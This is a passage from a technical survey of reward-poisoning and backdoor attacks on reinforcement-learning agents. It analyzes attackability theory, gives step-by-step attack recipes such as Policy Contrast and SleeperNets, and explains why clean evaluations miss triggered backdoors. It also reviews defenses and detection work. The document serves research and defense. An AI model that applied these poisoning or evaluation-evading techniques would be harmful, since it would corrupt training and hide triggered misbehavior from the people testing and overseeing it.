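| CartPole, expert | Dueling DQN | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper, random | DDPG | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hopper, expert | DDPG | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Walker2d, expert | SAC | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 5 |

The attack brought the learner closer to the target every time, but the published abstract's phrase "limited budgets" describes some results better than others. On Acrobot with a random target, the average change to the reward was an eighth of the gap between the best and worst policies. On Walker2d with an expert target, it was nearly twice the gap, and the learner was still well off target.

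Expert targets were harder to install than random ones on all four of these tasks. This may be because a random policy makes the robot fall almost at once, so the learner has to match it in only a few states. An expert policy keeps the robot moving through many more states, each with its own target action.

In a second experiment, Xu and Singh gave the attacker a fixed total budget, after which the learner received the true rewards. If the budget wasn't too small, learners on HalfCheetah and MountainCar stayed close to the target for a long time afterwards. The attack had never changed the rewards for the target actions themselves, so a learner that kept to those actions received no rewards that contradicted its estimates. It could only correct its estimates of the other actions by retrying ones it had already rejected. A rival attack that also raised the rewards for target actions had to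 alter every reward and ran out of budget early. The learner then received less for those actions than it expected, and it abandoned the target much sooner.

### Poisoning a data set for an unknown learner

An attacker can poison rewards to make an online learner avoid an action and so stop collecting evidence about it. This doesn't work on a learner trained on stored data, because changing the rewards doesn't change which actions the data contains. If an expert produced some of the data, the learner can still see how the expert behaved.

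Algorithms for stored data are usually pessimistic, which means that they avoid actions the data set doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that any efficient algorithm will find nearly the best policy among those the data covers. Their Policy Contrast Attack, published in 2024, uses this prediction to decide which rewards to change:

1. Reverse the sign of every reward in a copy of the data, and train on it. The result is close to the worst policy that the data supports.
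2. Train on the original data to get a good policy. Then give a very low reward to every action close to that policy's choices and train again, which produces a different good policy. Repeat until there are five.
3. In the data set that the victim will use, add a bonus to actions close to the bad policy's and assign a low reward to actions close to any of the good policies'. Where the two overlap, the bonus takes priority.

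The second step is necessary because a learner kept from the best policy would otherwise choose another good one. In tests, doing both did more damage than only rewarding the bad policy or only penalizing the good ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on data from D4RL, a benchmark whose scores run from about 0 for random behavior to about 100 for an expert. The total change to the rewards could not exceed the amount needed to reverse 30% of them. The attacker trained its own policies with a different algorithm from the victim's. The table gives the victim's average score over five runs at the end of training, rounded to whole numbers. "Promote" and "invert" adapt the 2022 online attacks, and both use a random policy.

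| Data set | Victim | No attack | Random 30% reversed | Promote | Invert | Policy Contrast | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91 | 90 | 89 | 81 | 76 | 13 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 106 | 100 | 88 | 97 | 82 | 17 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 82 | 77 | 77 | 80 | 73 | 68 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | IQL | 44 | 44 | 2 | 44 | 38 | 1 |
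| Walker2d, replay | IQL | 80 | 79 | 60 | 38 | 32 | 0 |
| Hopper, replay | CQL | 85 | 25 | 86 | 19 | 30 | 1 |

Policy Contrast was the most damaging of the limited attacks on four of the six data sets. It reduced the combined score by 32%, compared with 26% for the "invert" attack and 15% for random reversal. On HalfCheetah replay data, the "promote" attack did severe damage while Policy Contrast did little. On Hopper replay data, even random reversal did more damage than Policy Contrast. The method's advantage is therefore inconsistent, and an attacker without access to the victim couldn't tell in advance which attack would work best.

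The last column suggests that the data limits the damage. Replay data contains everything a learner did while it was still improving, including its early failures, and reversing all the rewards drives the victim's performance down to the level of those failures. The medium data for Walker2d comes from a single, fairly capable policy. A pessimistic victim can hardly stray from that policy, so it scores 68 even with every reward reversed.

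The attack's effect also depends on the algorithm. On the Hopper medium-expert data, the attack harmed all four algorithms that Xu and colleagues tested, but AWAC did much better than the other three.

### Why an efficient learner is cheap to attack

All the attacks in this section except VA2C-P assume the victim finds the best policy for whatever rewards it receives, so the details of its algorithm hardly matter.

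For online learners, this assumption limits the attacker's cost, much as low regret does in bandit tasks. Xu and Singh state it as follows. With a probability of at least 1 − p, the learner's actions over the whole of training are within an average distance δ of the best ones for the rewards it observes. Since the penalty at each step is Δ times the distance from the target, the expected cost satisfies

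average alteration per step ≤ Δ × (δ + p)

At Δ = 5, the attack cost for a learner with δ = 0.02 and p = 0.01 is at most 0.15 per step. If the learner took twice as long to settle, the cost could be up to about twice as high. Slow learning is still a poor defense because it also wastes more training when there is no attack.

The assumption is well founded for tabular learning, because standard tabular algorithms have proven limits on their regret. Deep learners have no comparable guarantee, so Xu and Singh assume that the learner can master the altered task. They argue that immediate penalties with a consistent direction should make the task easy to learn.

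The reported results only partly support this assumption. On Acrobot, the learner was off target on 2% of steps, which fits the assumption well. On CartPole with an expert target, it was off target on 24% of steps. The attacker changed the reward by 5 on each of those steps, so the average change across all steps was larger than the true reward. An algorithm tuned for a task's true rewards may learn much less efficiently from false ones.

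A victim that fails to learn the altered task may never find a good policy for the true one either, so an attacker who only wants to do harm can tolerate some failure. An attacker with a target policy, however, needs the victim to learn well.

### What these attackers still need

"Black-box" describes what the attacker knows and implies little about what it can access. The online attacks on deep learners alter few rewards, but they require access to nearly all of them. To penalize an action on 1% of steps, the attacker must be present whenever the learner takes that action, see the state and the action, and change the reward before the learner receives it. A hostile user with access to only a random tenth of the steps would need penalties ten times as large to have the same average effect. For action evasion on Hopper, that would mean subtracting 250 instead of 25.

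Rakhsha and colleagues motivate U2 with a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to push a product up a shopping site's rankings. This seller may well know nothing about the ranking algorithm. But U2 replaces every reward that every learner receives during exploration, whereas a seller who posts fake reviews leaves the genuine ones in place.

Even a perturbation of 25 is large on Hopper, about six times the gap in reward per step between the best and worst policies. On some tasks, a single altered reward would reveal the attack. In MountainCar, the true reward is −1 at every step, and the attack of Xu and colleagues subtracts 2.5, so anyone checking for rewards other than −1 would find it immediately.

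Choosing the size of the penalty also takes some knowledge of the task. Xu and colleagues set theirs by estimating the returns of the best and worst policies, which an outsider could only guess at. They found that small penalties had little effect, and that above a certain size, larger ones did no further harm. An outsider could therefore choose a large penalty, but it would be easier to notice. An attacker with a high-performing target policy needs still more knowledge, because Xu and Singh obtained their medium and expert targets by training in the environment.

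The Policy Contrast attacker must be able to read the whole data set, rewrite rewards anywhere in it, and train six policies of its own. A dishonest data supplier could do all of this before delivering the data, since the attacker doesn't have to intervene during training.

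## Are some tasks intrinsically hard to attack?

Some tasks are hard to attack, at least when the learner assumes that rewards follow a simple pattern. The penalty attacks in earlier sections lower the rewards of unwanted actions one at a time and leave the target action's reward unchanged. This works on a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each action. Many learners instead describe each action by a short list of numbers, called features, and estimate how much each feature adds to the reward. A false reward for one action then also changes the estimates for other actions that share its features, sometimes in the direction the attacker doesn't want.

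### Three articles and two features

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) illustrates this with a small bandit task. Suppose its three actions are articles that a news site can show. Each article has two features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to discover the weights, which are both 1.

| Article | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
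| A | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 3 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The attacker wants the site to show article A and, to keep the total change to rewards small, doesn't alter A's reward. That reward equals the second weight, so the second weight must stay at 1. The attacker can still change the first weight to any number w, which gives article B a reward of 2 + w and article C a reward of 2 − w. These always add up to 4, so lowering one raises the other. At least one of them is therefore always 2 or more, which is higher than A's reward of 1.

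If the site had only articles A and B, the attack would be easy, because setting w to −2 would lower B's reward to 0 and leave A's at 1.

The attacker can send rewards that don't fit any pair of weights. The obstacle is that LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such tasks, still fits two weights to all the rewards it has received, then adds a bonus for articles whose estimates are uncertain. If it showed A almost every time, nearly all its data would be true rewards for A, and its estimate of the second weight would settle near 1. Either B or C would then look better than A, so LinUCB would stop showing A.

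The attacker can still succeed by falsifying A's reward as well. With weights of 0 and −0.1, A has a reward of −0.1 and the other two articles have −0.2. The attacker has to lower the reward of A, the article it is promoting, by 1.1 every time the site shows it. Over a million rounds, these changes add up to about 1.1 million.

"Robust" in this literature therefore usually means that an attack requires a large total alteration to the rewards. Wang and colleagues call a task attackable if, for every learner with sublinear regret, some attack makes the learner choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a total alteration that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Some targets cannot be reached with any amount of alteration. If B had features (1, 1) and C had (−1, 1), A's reward would always be the average of theirs, and no weights could make it strictly the best.

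The definition also means that a task counts as unattackable if just one learner with sublinear regret withstands every attack whose total change to the rewards is sublinear. Other learners may still be vulnerable on the same task. For example, an attacker could mislead a learner that ignored the features and kept three separate averages by subtracting 2.1 from B's reward and 0.1 from C's whenever the learner tried them. Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary bandit task, in which every action has its own feature, is always attackable, which agrees with earlier results by Jun and colleagues. Researchers call this protection intrinsic to the task, but a learner gets it only by using the shared features.

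The protection also depends on which article the attacker targets. With weights of −1 and 0, article C keeps its true reward of 1, while A falls to 0 and B to −1. An attacker can therefore make the learner choose C with little poisoning. Since C and A have the same true reward, an attacker who only wants to harm the site can do as much damage by promoting C as by promoting A.

### A limit on the rewards

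Shared features aren't the only obstacle. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a task with an ordinary table of states in which reward poisoning fails because every observed reward has to lie between 0 and 1. The task has two states, and each episode lasts two steps:

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
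|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to stay in whichever state it is in, but cannot alter the rewards for staying. From state 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the learner instead switches and then stays in state 2, it earns the switching reward plus 0.6. The attacker cannot lower the switching reward below 0, so this route earns at least 0.6 and the attack fails.

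Without the lower limit, an observed reward of −0.2 for switching would be enough. Rangi and colleagues prove that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker who doesn't know the task can install any target policy by altering rewards by a total that grows roughly like √T over T episodes. They get the same growth rate with bounded rewards if the attacker can also change the learner's actions. Whenever the learner picks an unwanted action, this attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0.

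As in the earlier penalty attacks, an attacker who leaves the target policy's rewards alone keeps the total change to rewards sublinear in time. But a total that grows linearly can still be small. In the two-state task, an attacker who does change the target policy's rewards can raise the reward for staying in state 1 from 0.25 to 0.31 and lower both switching rewards to 0. Staying twice then earns 0.62, which is more than 0.6. Once the learner follows the target policy from state 1, the attacker changes its rewards by a total of 0.12 per episode.

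### From bandits to linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the analysis of linear bandits to tasks with many states. They study linear MDPs, in which each pair of state and action has a list of d features, φ(s, a). The average reward at step h is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ

In a linear MDP, the features also determine the probabilities of the next state. There are d fixed probability distributions over next states, and the features of a state-action pair are the weights used to mix them. The reward and the expected value of the next state are then both weighted sums of the same features, and so are the Q-values. An ordinary table is the special case with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

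Their test for whether an attacker can install a target policy π† is an optimization problem. Episodes last H steps, θₕ stands for the true reward weights at step h, and θₕ† stands for the attacker's false ones. The attacker chooses the false weights so as to

maximize ε

subject to

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every action a other than the target action
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
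3. ‖θₕ†‖ ≤ √d

The first two lines apply at every step h, but only to states that the target policy sometimes visits at that step. Q† is the Q-value under the false rewards if the learner follows the target policy after its first action.

Line 1 makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. Each Q-value is a sum of expected rewards, so it is linear in the false weights.

**Line 2** keeps the rewards for target actions at their true values. The attacker then pays nothing while the learner follows the target policy.

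Line 3 limits the norm of the vector of false weights, so that no single false reward can be arbitrarily large. This constraint is quadratic, which makes the problem a convex quadratic program. Standard software can solve it if there are finitely many states and actions.

The solution, ε*, is the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target policy look best without changing that policy's rewards. In the three-article task, A trails the better of the other two articles by 1 + |w|, so the attacker does best with w = 0, which gives ε* = −1. By the theorem, an attack whose total perturbation grows sublinearly exists exactly when ε* is positive. Unlike the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues, which concern the size of a single perturbation, ε* concerns how the total grows.

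Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their program covers the two-state task of Rangi and colleagues, with ε* = −0.1. This value, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6, is correct if episodes can start in either state and false rewards can't be negative. But line 3 on its own allows negative rewards. The task has four state-action pairs, so the weights can have a length of up to 2, and the attacker could set both rewards for switching to −1. The margin would then be 0.9, and the task would count as attackable. Whether a task counts as attackable can therefore depend on the limit the analyst puts on the false rewards.

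### Why a positive margin should be enough

If ε* is positive, the attacker uses the false weights from the solution. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces the reward with the one those weights give. On target actions the attacker does nothing, and by line 2 the true rewards already match those given by the false weights.

The learner therefore sees a consistent task in which it loses at least ε* each time it departs from the target policy. Since each alteration is bounded, the regret argument for bandits applies here too, and a learner with sublinear regret can be attacked with a sublinear total change to its rewards.

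This proof seems to have a gap. Line 1 assumes the learner returns to the target policy after one wrong action, and it does not cover states the target policy never visits. Suppose every episode of the two-state task starts in state 1. The attacker can satisfy all three lines by setting the rewards for switching in state 1 and staying in state 2 to 0, even if switching in state 2 still earns 1. But the learner can then switch twice and earn 0 + 1 = 1, more than the 0.5 for staying. In this task the attacker could fix the problem by also lowering the reward for switching in state 2. When actions share features, that may be impossible, so the theorem appears to need an extra condition on the unvisited states.

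### Why a cheap attack needs a positive margin

For the other direction, it is enough to find one learner with sublinear regret that no cheap attack can steer to the target. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which fits Q-values to the features by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. They argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that ε* is negative but a cheap attack works. The learner then follows the target policy in almost every episode, so it visits each state on the target's path a number of times proportional to T.
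2. The total alteration is sublinear, so its average effect on the data from those visits shrinks to zero. The learner's Q-values for the target actions approach their true values.
3. When the learner chooses a target action, the estimate plus the bonus for that action must be at least as high as for any other. As training goes on, the bonuses shrink and the estimates have to justify the choice by themselves.
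4. Those estimates correspond to a set of false weights that satisfies lines 2 and 3 and gives a margin of at least zero. This contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative.

The case ε* = 0 needs a separate argument. A successful attack must make the target strictly best, and no weights that satisfy the three lines can do that.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe the learner as "vanilla" LSVI-UCB, but their proof changes its regularization, which pulls the estimated weights toward zero. The original algorithm keeps regularization constant. The version in the proof increases it in proportion to √t, where t is the number of episodes so far, so that the weights satisfy line 3. Its regret bound grows like T^(3/4), compared with √T for the original. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the original algorithm is safe.

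### Attacking without knowing the weights

Solving the program requires the true weights, but an attacker can estimate the ones it needs. Wang and colleagues' attack has two stages. For the first √T rounds, the attacker sends rewards from an invented task in which the target is the best action. The learner soon chooses the target most of the time, and the attacker records the true rewards. In the second stage, the attacker uses these records to solve the program and, if the margin is positive, attacks with the resulting weights.

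The rewards from the first stage would still distort the learner's estimates, so the attacker corrects for them all at once, the first time the learner chooses the target in the second stage. This one change can be about √T times as large as the average error it corrects. Wang and colleagues prove that the total change to the rewards grows roughly like T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate false rewards. They acknowledge that a learner that monitors its rewards for sudden changes could detect the switch between stages.

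Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a similar method for linear MDPs. In the first stage, false rewards steer the learner to the target policy while the attacker collects true rewards along its path. In the second, the attacker estimates how much better each alternative could be and designs penalties that are zero on target actions. If the first stage lasts T₁ episodes, the total cost is at most of the order of

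H · T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · (√(T · T₁) + T/√T₁)

where S is the number of states. A longer first stage costs more but gives better estimates. Setting T₁ to √T balances the two terms in brackets, and both become T^(3/4).

This bound assumes that the learner is of a particular type that builds a model of the task, that the first stage succeeds in time, and that the learner's regret stays limited when the rewards change between stages. If either stage fails its check, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that a different attack might still work.

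With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, the other factors in the bound multiply T^(3/4) by about 200,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker can change them by at most 10 in total per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound only drops below that trivial limit after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

### Testing the prediction on control tasks

Few real tasks are linear MDPs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, which trains neural networks to produce features that make a task approximately linear. Training is random, so each run gives different features, and the sign of ε* can differ between runs. They repeated the training on each task until they had 100 learned versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust.

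They then used the white-box attack on every version for up to 20,000 episodes. The target policies were to run backward in HalfCheetah, climb the wrong hill in MountainCar, and hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright in Pendulum.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost growth slowed | Predicted vulnerable: goal reached | Predicted robust: cost growth did not slow | Predicted robust: goal not reached |
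|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The sign of ε* predicted the outcome well in these tests, but the attacker still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the versions classed as robust. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows an attack to succeed by corrupting the rewards heavily.

The test is easier to pass than it looks. The attack uses the weights from the program, and when ε* is negative, those weights don't make the target policy best, so it is unsurprising that the attack usually fails. A harder test would use attacks that can also alter the rewards for target actions, and measure how much they must change the rewards to succeed.

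The measure of how the total alteration grows is also loose. It fits a straight line to the total over the first 500 episodes and checks whether later totals fall below that line. An attack that altered rewards by 1 per episode at first and by 0.5 after that would pass, although its total grows in proportion to time.

### The task or its description?

The same HalfCheetah task appears in both the vulnerable and the robust group, with the same robot physics and the same attacker's goal. Only the learned features differ. The program therefore classifies a description of the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge in their theoretical section that there may be no guarantee for the original task. In their conclusion, however, they claim that the program accurately predicts attacks in the original environments, and they call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard". The experiments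 support the narrower claim that ε* helps predict how this attack will fare against a learner that uses those features.

Errors in the features, which CTRL has to estimate, could also change the result. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added random noise to the program's inputs. Noise in the reward weights rarely changed the sign of the result when ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1. When ε* was closer to zero, the program gave the right sign only 60% of the time at the highest noise level. Even small amounts of noise in the features often reversed the sign.

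The paper does not report clean return for any of these experiments. Its percentages for reaching the goal are based on simple signs of the target behavior, such as a negative average speed in HalfCheetah. In MountainCar, the sign is an average position to the left of the start, so a car that climbs neither hill could count as a success for the attacker. The learning curves show the distance between the weights of the learner's neural network and the target policy's, which is a poor measure of behavior because networks with very different weights can choose the same actions.

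The missing clean returns matter most for the robust group, where the attacker typically kept altering rewards heavily until the end of training and the learner typically didn't adopt the target policy. Without those returns, it's unclear whether the learner still learned the original task or learned nothing useful.

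## What can a clean evaluation miss?

A clean return is an average over the episodes the tester ran, so it doesn't measure how the policy behaves in situations that never came up. An attack can leave that average almost unchanged and still control what the policy does in the few situations the attacker cares about.

### How many test episodes are enough?

Suppose a policy misbehaves in one episode in 1,000 and acts normally in the rest. Each test episode looks normal with a probability of 0.999, so 100 independent episodes all look normal with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once, the tester needs n episodes, where

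0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

| Share of episodes with misbehavior | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the rate. By the same rule, a tester who has watched 100 normal episodes can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of episodes go wrong.

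The tester also has to notice the bad episode. Suppose normal episodes have an average return of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and bad ones return 0. If one episode in 1,000 is bad, the average falls by only 0.1, and the tester needs about 40,000 episodes before that drop equals two standard errors. A single return of 0 would stand out in a list of the lowest returns, so testers should read that list as well as the average. If the attacker's target behavior doesn't lower the return, neither the list nor the average will reveal it.

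### Attacks on a few states

When a poisoned policy differs from the best policy in only one state, the clean return it loses is

loss = expected discounted visits to that state × (Q-value of the best action − Q-value of the attacker's action)

The loss depends on how often the poisoned policy visits each state and on the optimal policy's Q-values there. A state that the poisoned policy rarely visits contributes little to the loss, however bad the attacker's action is there.

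On the five-state chain, the loss can be exactly zero. In the speed experiments, the attacker wanted the learner to move left into the wall in the left-most state and right everywhere else, and each episode began next to the goal. From there, an unpoisoned policy and a fully poisoned one both step into the goal, so every test episode returns 0.9 and running more episodes would not reveal the poisoning.

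From the left-most state, the honest policy returns 0.385, while the poisoned one hits the wall forever and returns −1. The formula gives the same difference: 10 discounted visits times a gap of 0.1385 is 1.385. If the tester runs one episode from each of the four states before the goal, the average return is 0.634 for the honest policy and 0.287 for the poisoned one. These four episodes are enough because the chain has only four starting states, whereas a task whose states consist of 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion.

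### Two figures for a backdoor

A backdoor is the extreme case of an attack on a few states, because the attacker decides when the signal that triggers it appears. If the signal never occurs in testing, ordinary test episodes will not reveal the backdoor, no matter how many are run.

Researchers report two figures for such an attack:

- The success rate is how often the policy takes the attacker's chosen action when the signal is present.
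- The benign return is the return when the signal is absent, usually compared with that of a policy trained without an attack.

The attacker wants the policy to score well without the signal and the attack to succeed with it. An unpoisoned policy and a successfully backdoored one would therefore both score well in a test without the signal.

### Why fixed false rewards often fail

Early backdoor attacks gave the learner a fixed bonus c for taking the target action when the signal was present, and a penalty of c for any other action. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that for every c, this method fails in some tasks.

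In their first example, the target action pays c, while the other action costs c but leads to a state that pays c on every later step. At γ = 0.9, those later payments are worth 9c, so the learner does better by refusing the target action. (The paper puts the threshold at γ = 1/2. Discounting the first of the later payments, as the second example does, gives 2/3.)

The second example has a high success rate but a poor benign return. A short route and a long route lead to the same prize, also worth c, and the signal appears on a fraction β of steps. The long route has one more step on which the learner might collect the bonus, so it is the better route if γ > 1 − β. At γ = 0.99, the signal must appear on more than 1% of steps for this to happen. If the bonus were 40 times the prize, the threshold would fall to 0.025%. Large bonuses make the target action more attractive, but they also distort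 ordinary behavior.

The SleeperNets attack instead adjusts the false rewards to the situation. In theory, the best policy for the altered task then always obeys the signal and is also the best policy for the true task when the signal is absent. Rathbun and colleagues compared it with a version of TrojDRL, an older attack with fixed rewards:

| Task | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: benign return | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: benign return |
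|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |

Benign return is a percentage of an unpoisoned learner's return, capped at 100%. Fixed rewards worked well on half of the tasks, including both Atari games, Breakout and Q*bert. On Car Racing, they ruined the learner's ordinary driving, which any clean evaluation would reveal. The averages cover three training runs, and some benign returns varied widely between runs. Rathbun and colleagues also measured benign returns during training rather than in a separate test, so the figures are closer to what the victim would see in the training log.

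### Keeping rewards in their natural range

SleeperNets does not limit the size of its false rewards. On Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line check for rewards outside that range would find these without false alarms, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025) examines attacks in which every false reward must stay within the natural range. Suppose that range is 0 to 1, the target action ends the episode, and another action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9, but the attacker can give the target action a reward of at most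 1, so false rewards alone cannot make it worth more than the alternative.

On Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time when it could poison 0.5% of steps with rewards of any size. When the limit kept its rewards in range, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time, even though it could poison 10% of steps. On CAGE-2, a simulated task of defending a computer network, neither older attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. Both still worked on Breakout, probably because a single wrong move there rarely matters.

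The new attack, Q-Incept, succeeded 100% of the time on five of the seven tasks, 93.2% on CAGE-2 and 61.6% on Highway Merge. But it also alters the learner's stored record of what it observed and did. When Rathbun and colleagues didn't alter the recorded actions, success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Keeping rewards within their natural range therefore doesn't stop a backdoor, but it can force the attacker to get access to more than the rewards.

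### A backdoor from rewards alone

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, planted backdoors by changing only the rewards in the learner's stored experience. Their signal is a kind of state that normally trained policies rarely encounter, which makes the attack a direct extension of the rare-state attacks on the chain. The margin ε works as it did in the minimum-change attacks. These are the returns for two simulated walking robots:

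| Robot and margin | Signal absent | Signal present |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no attack | 3,486 | 3,449 |
| Hopper, ε = 0.25 | 3,251 | 517 |
| Hopper, ε = 0.5 | 3,410 | 610 |
| Walker2D, no attack | 3,541 | 3,350 |
| Walker2D, ε = 0.25 | 3,378 | 962 |
| Walker2D, ε = 0.5 | 2,635 | 507 |

At ε = 0.5, the poisoned Hopper agent lost 2.18% of its return without the signal and 82.31% with it. If the signal appeared in one test episode in 1,000, the average return would fall from 3,410 to about 3,407.

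The paper's abstract combines this result with the one for Walker2D at ε = 0.25, where the policy lost 4.59% of its return without the signal and 71.27% with it. At ε = 0.5, Walker2D lost 26% even without the signal, and a tester who had a normal policy for comparison would probably notice. So the attacker has to choose the margin well, but it starts by training its own normal policy and presumably has a copy of the task on which to try several values. On CartPole, ε = 4 reduced the return with the signal from 464 to 136 and barely changed the return without it.

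Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, but their table doesn't show how much the results varied. They also acknowledge that an attacker may not have access to the training buffer, and that making a robot fall over is an easier goal than redirecting it to a different task.

### A route that bypasses the reward channel

Developers often train policies against downloaded opponents. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) showed that a hostile opponent can plant a backdoor using only legal moves, even though it cannot read or change the victim's rewards, observations or network. When the victim behaves as the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while, so the victim earns more reward. Every reward the victim receives is genuine, so even a perfectly secure reward channel would not stop the attack.

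When the signal was injected at a rate of 3% during training, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 31.4% on one version of Pong to 91.3% on one version of Boxing. In every game, the backdoor succeeded more often on networks with a longer memory. The Boxing victim scored 82.6 against an opponent that never used the signal and 13.1 against one that used it in 30% of its steps.

The attack was sometimes visible in ordinary play. One Pong victim scored 15.3 without the signal, compared with 18.9 for the same kind of learner trained without an attack. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the victim scored 18.8, but the signal then worked only about a third of the time.

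Further training against normal players did little to remove the backdoor. On Surround, another Atari game, 128,000 extra steps reduced the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. A backdoored learner seldom encounters the signal in normal play, so it has few chances to correct its response.

### What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluation is clean only if the attacker cannot influence any part of it. Suppose a compromised scoring service adds a bonus of 1.1 to the bad action B in the two-action task. If the tester uses the same service, the poisoned policy scores 1.1 per step and an unpoisoned policy scores 1, so the poisoned policy looks better.

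Testing a policy in a second copy of a compromised simulator is no more independent than testing it in the first. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious simulator that neither reads nor changes rewards. It changes what happens on a small share of steps, and the victim's own code then correctly computes the rewards for those events. On three standard robot-control tasks, the attack's success rate was between 92.4% and 98.5%, and benign returns were close to those of unpoisoned learners. Rathbun and colleagues point out that defenses that compare a policy's behavior with clean data fail here because the victim has no clean data.

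A hostile simulator could also run without tampering whenever it detects a test. The safest check is therefore to run the policy somewhere the supplier doesn't control, such as a simulator from another source or a real machine. Even this tests the policy only in the situations that come up. Rathbun and colleagues moved their poisoned policies onto two physical robots, which did their jobs normally until the signal appeared. The first then drove into another robot, and the second crashed and dropped its load. Both policies would have passed a real-world test without the signal, even though such a test is fully independent of the simulator.

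As an immediate precaution, they recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss things.

### Searching for hidden failures

A tester can search for a backdoor instead of waiting for random episodes to trigger it. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a planning problem. Its program tries sequences of events in a simulator, checks whether the policy's return falls, and then tries variations of the most damaging sequences. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals. It found the backdoor more than 99% of the time in a contest between simulated humanoids, and it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points on a simulated wireless network.

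The method depends on a simulator, so the problem of independence also applies to it. By default it identifies failures by their low return, so it could miss a target behavior that scores well unless the tester specifies which outcomes are unacceptable. An unpoisoned policy may also have weaknesses that a thorough search will find, so a failure is a reason to fix the policy but doesn't prove that anyone attacked it.

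Testers may also find evidence of a backdoor in the policy's choices when the signal is absent. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *BehaviorGuard* that even then, backdoored policies have unusual probabilities in the tails of their action distributions. Liu and colleagues found that their victim's overall mix of actions closely resembled a normal player's. The two findings are compatible, since a change in the tails can leave the overall mix nearly the same, but they suggest that counting actions would not be enough to detect a backdoor.

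Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot cover every possibility and may miss rare signals, and they suggest repeating it with different random seeds. If a policy shows no misbehavior in 3,000 randomly chosen normal episodes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.1% of such episodes. A search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because it doesn't sample situations at the rate they occur in use.

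## Can a learner defend itself if it sees only the altered rewards?

A learner can't defend itself without some assumption about the attacker, or some reward that the attacker can't reach. Suppose a learner tries both actions in the two-action task many times and always receives 0 for G and 1 for B. Two different worlds produce exactly this data:

| Action | Observed reward | True reward in the honest world | True reward in the poisoned world |
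|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

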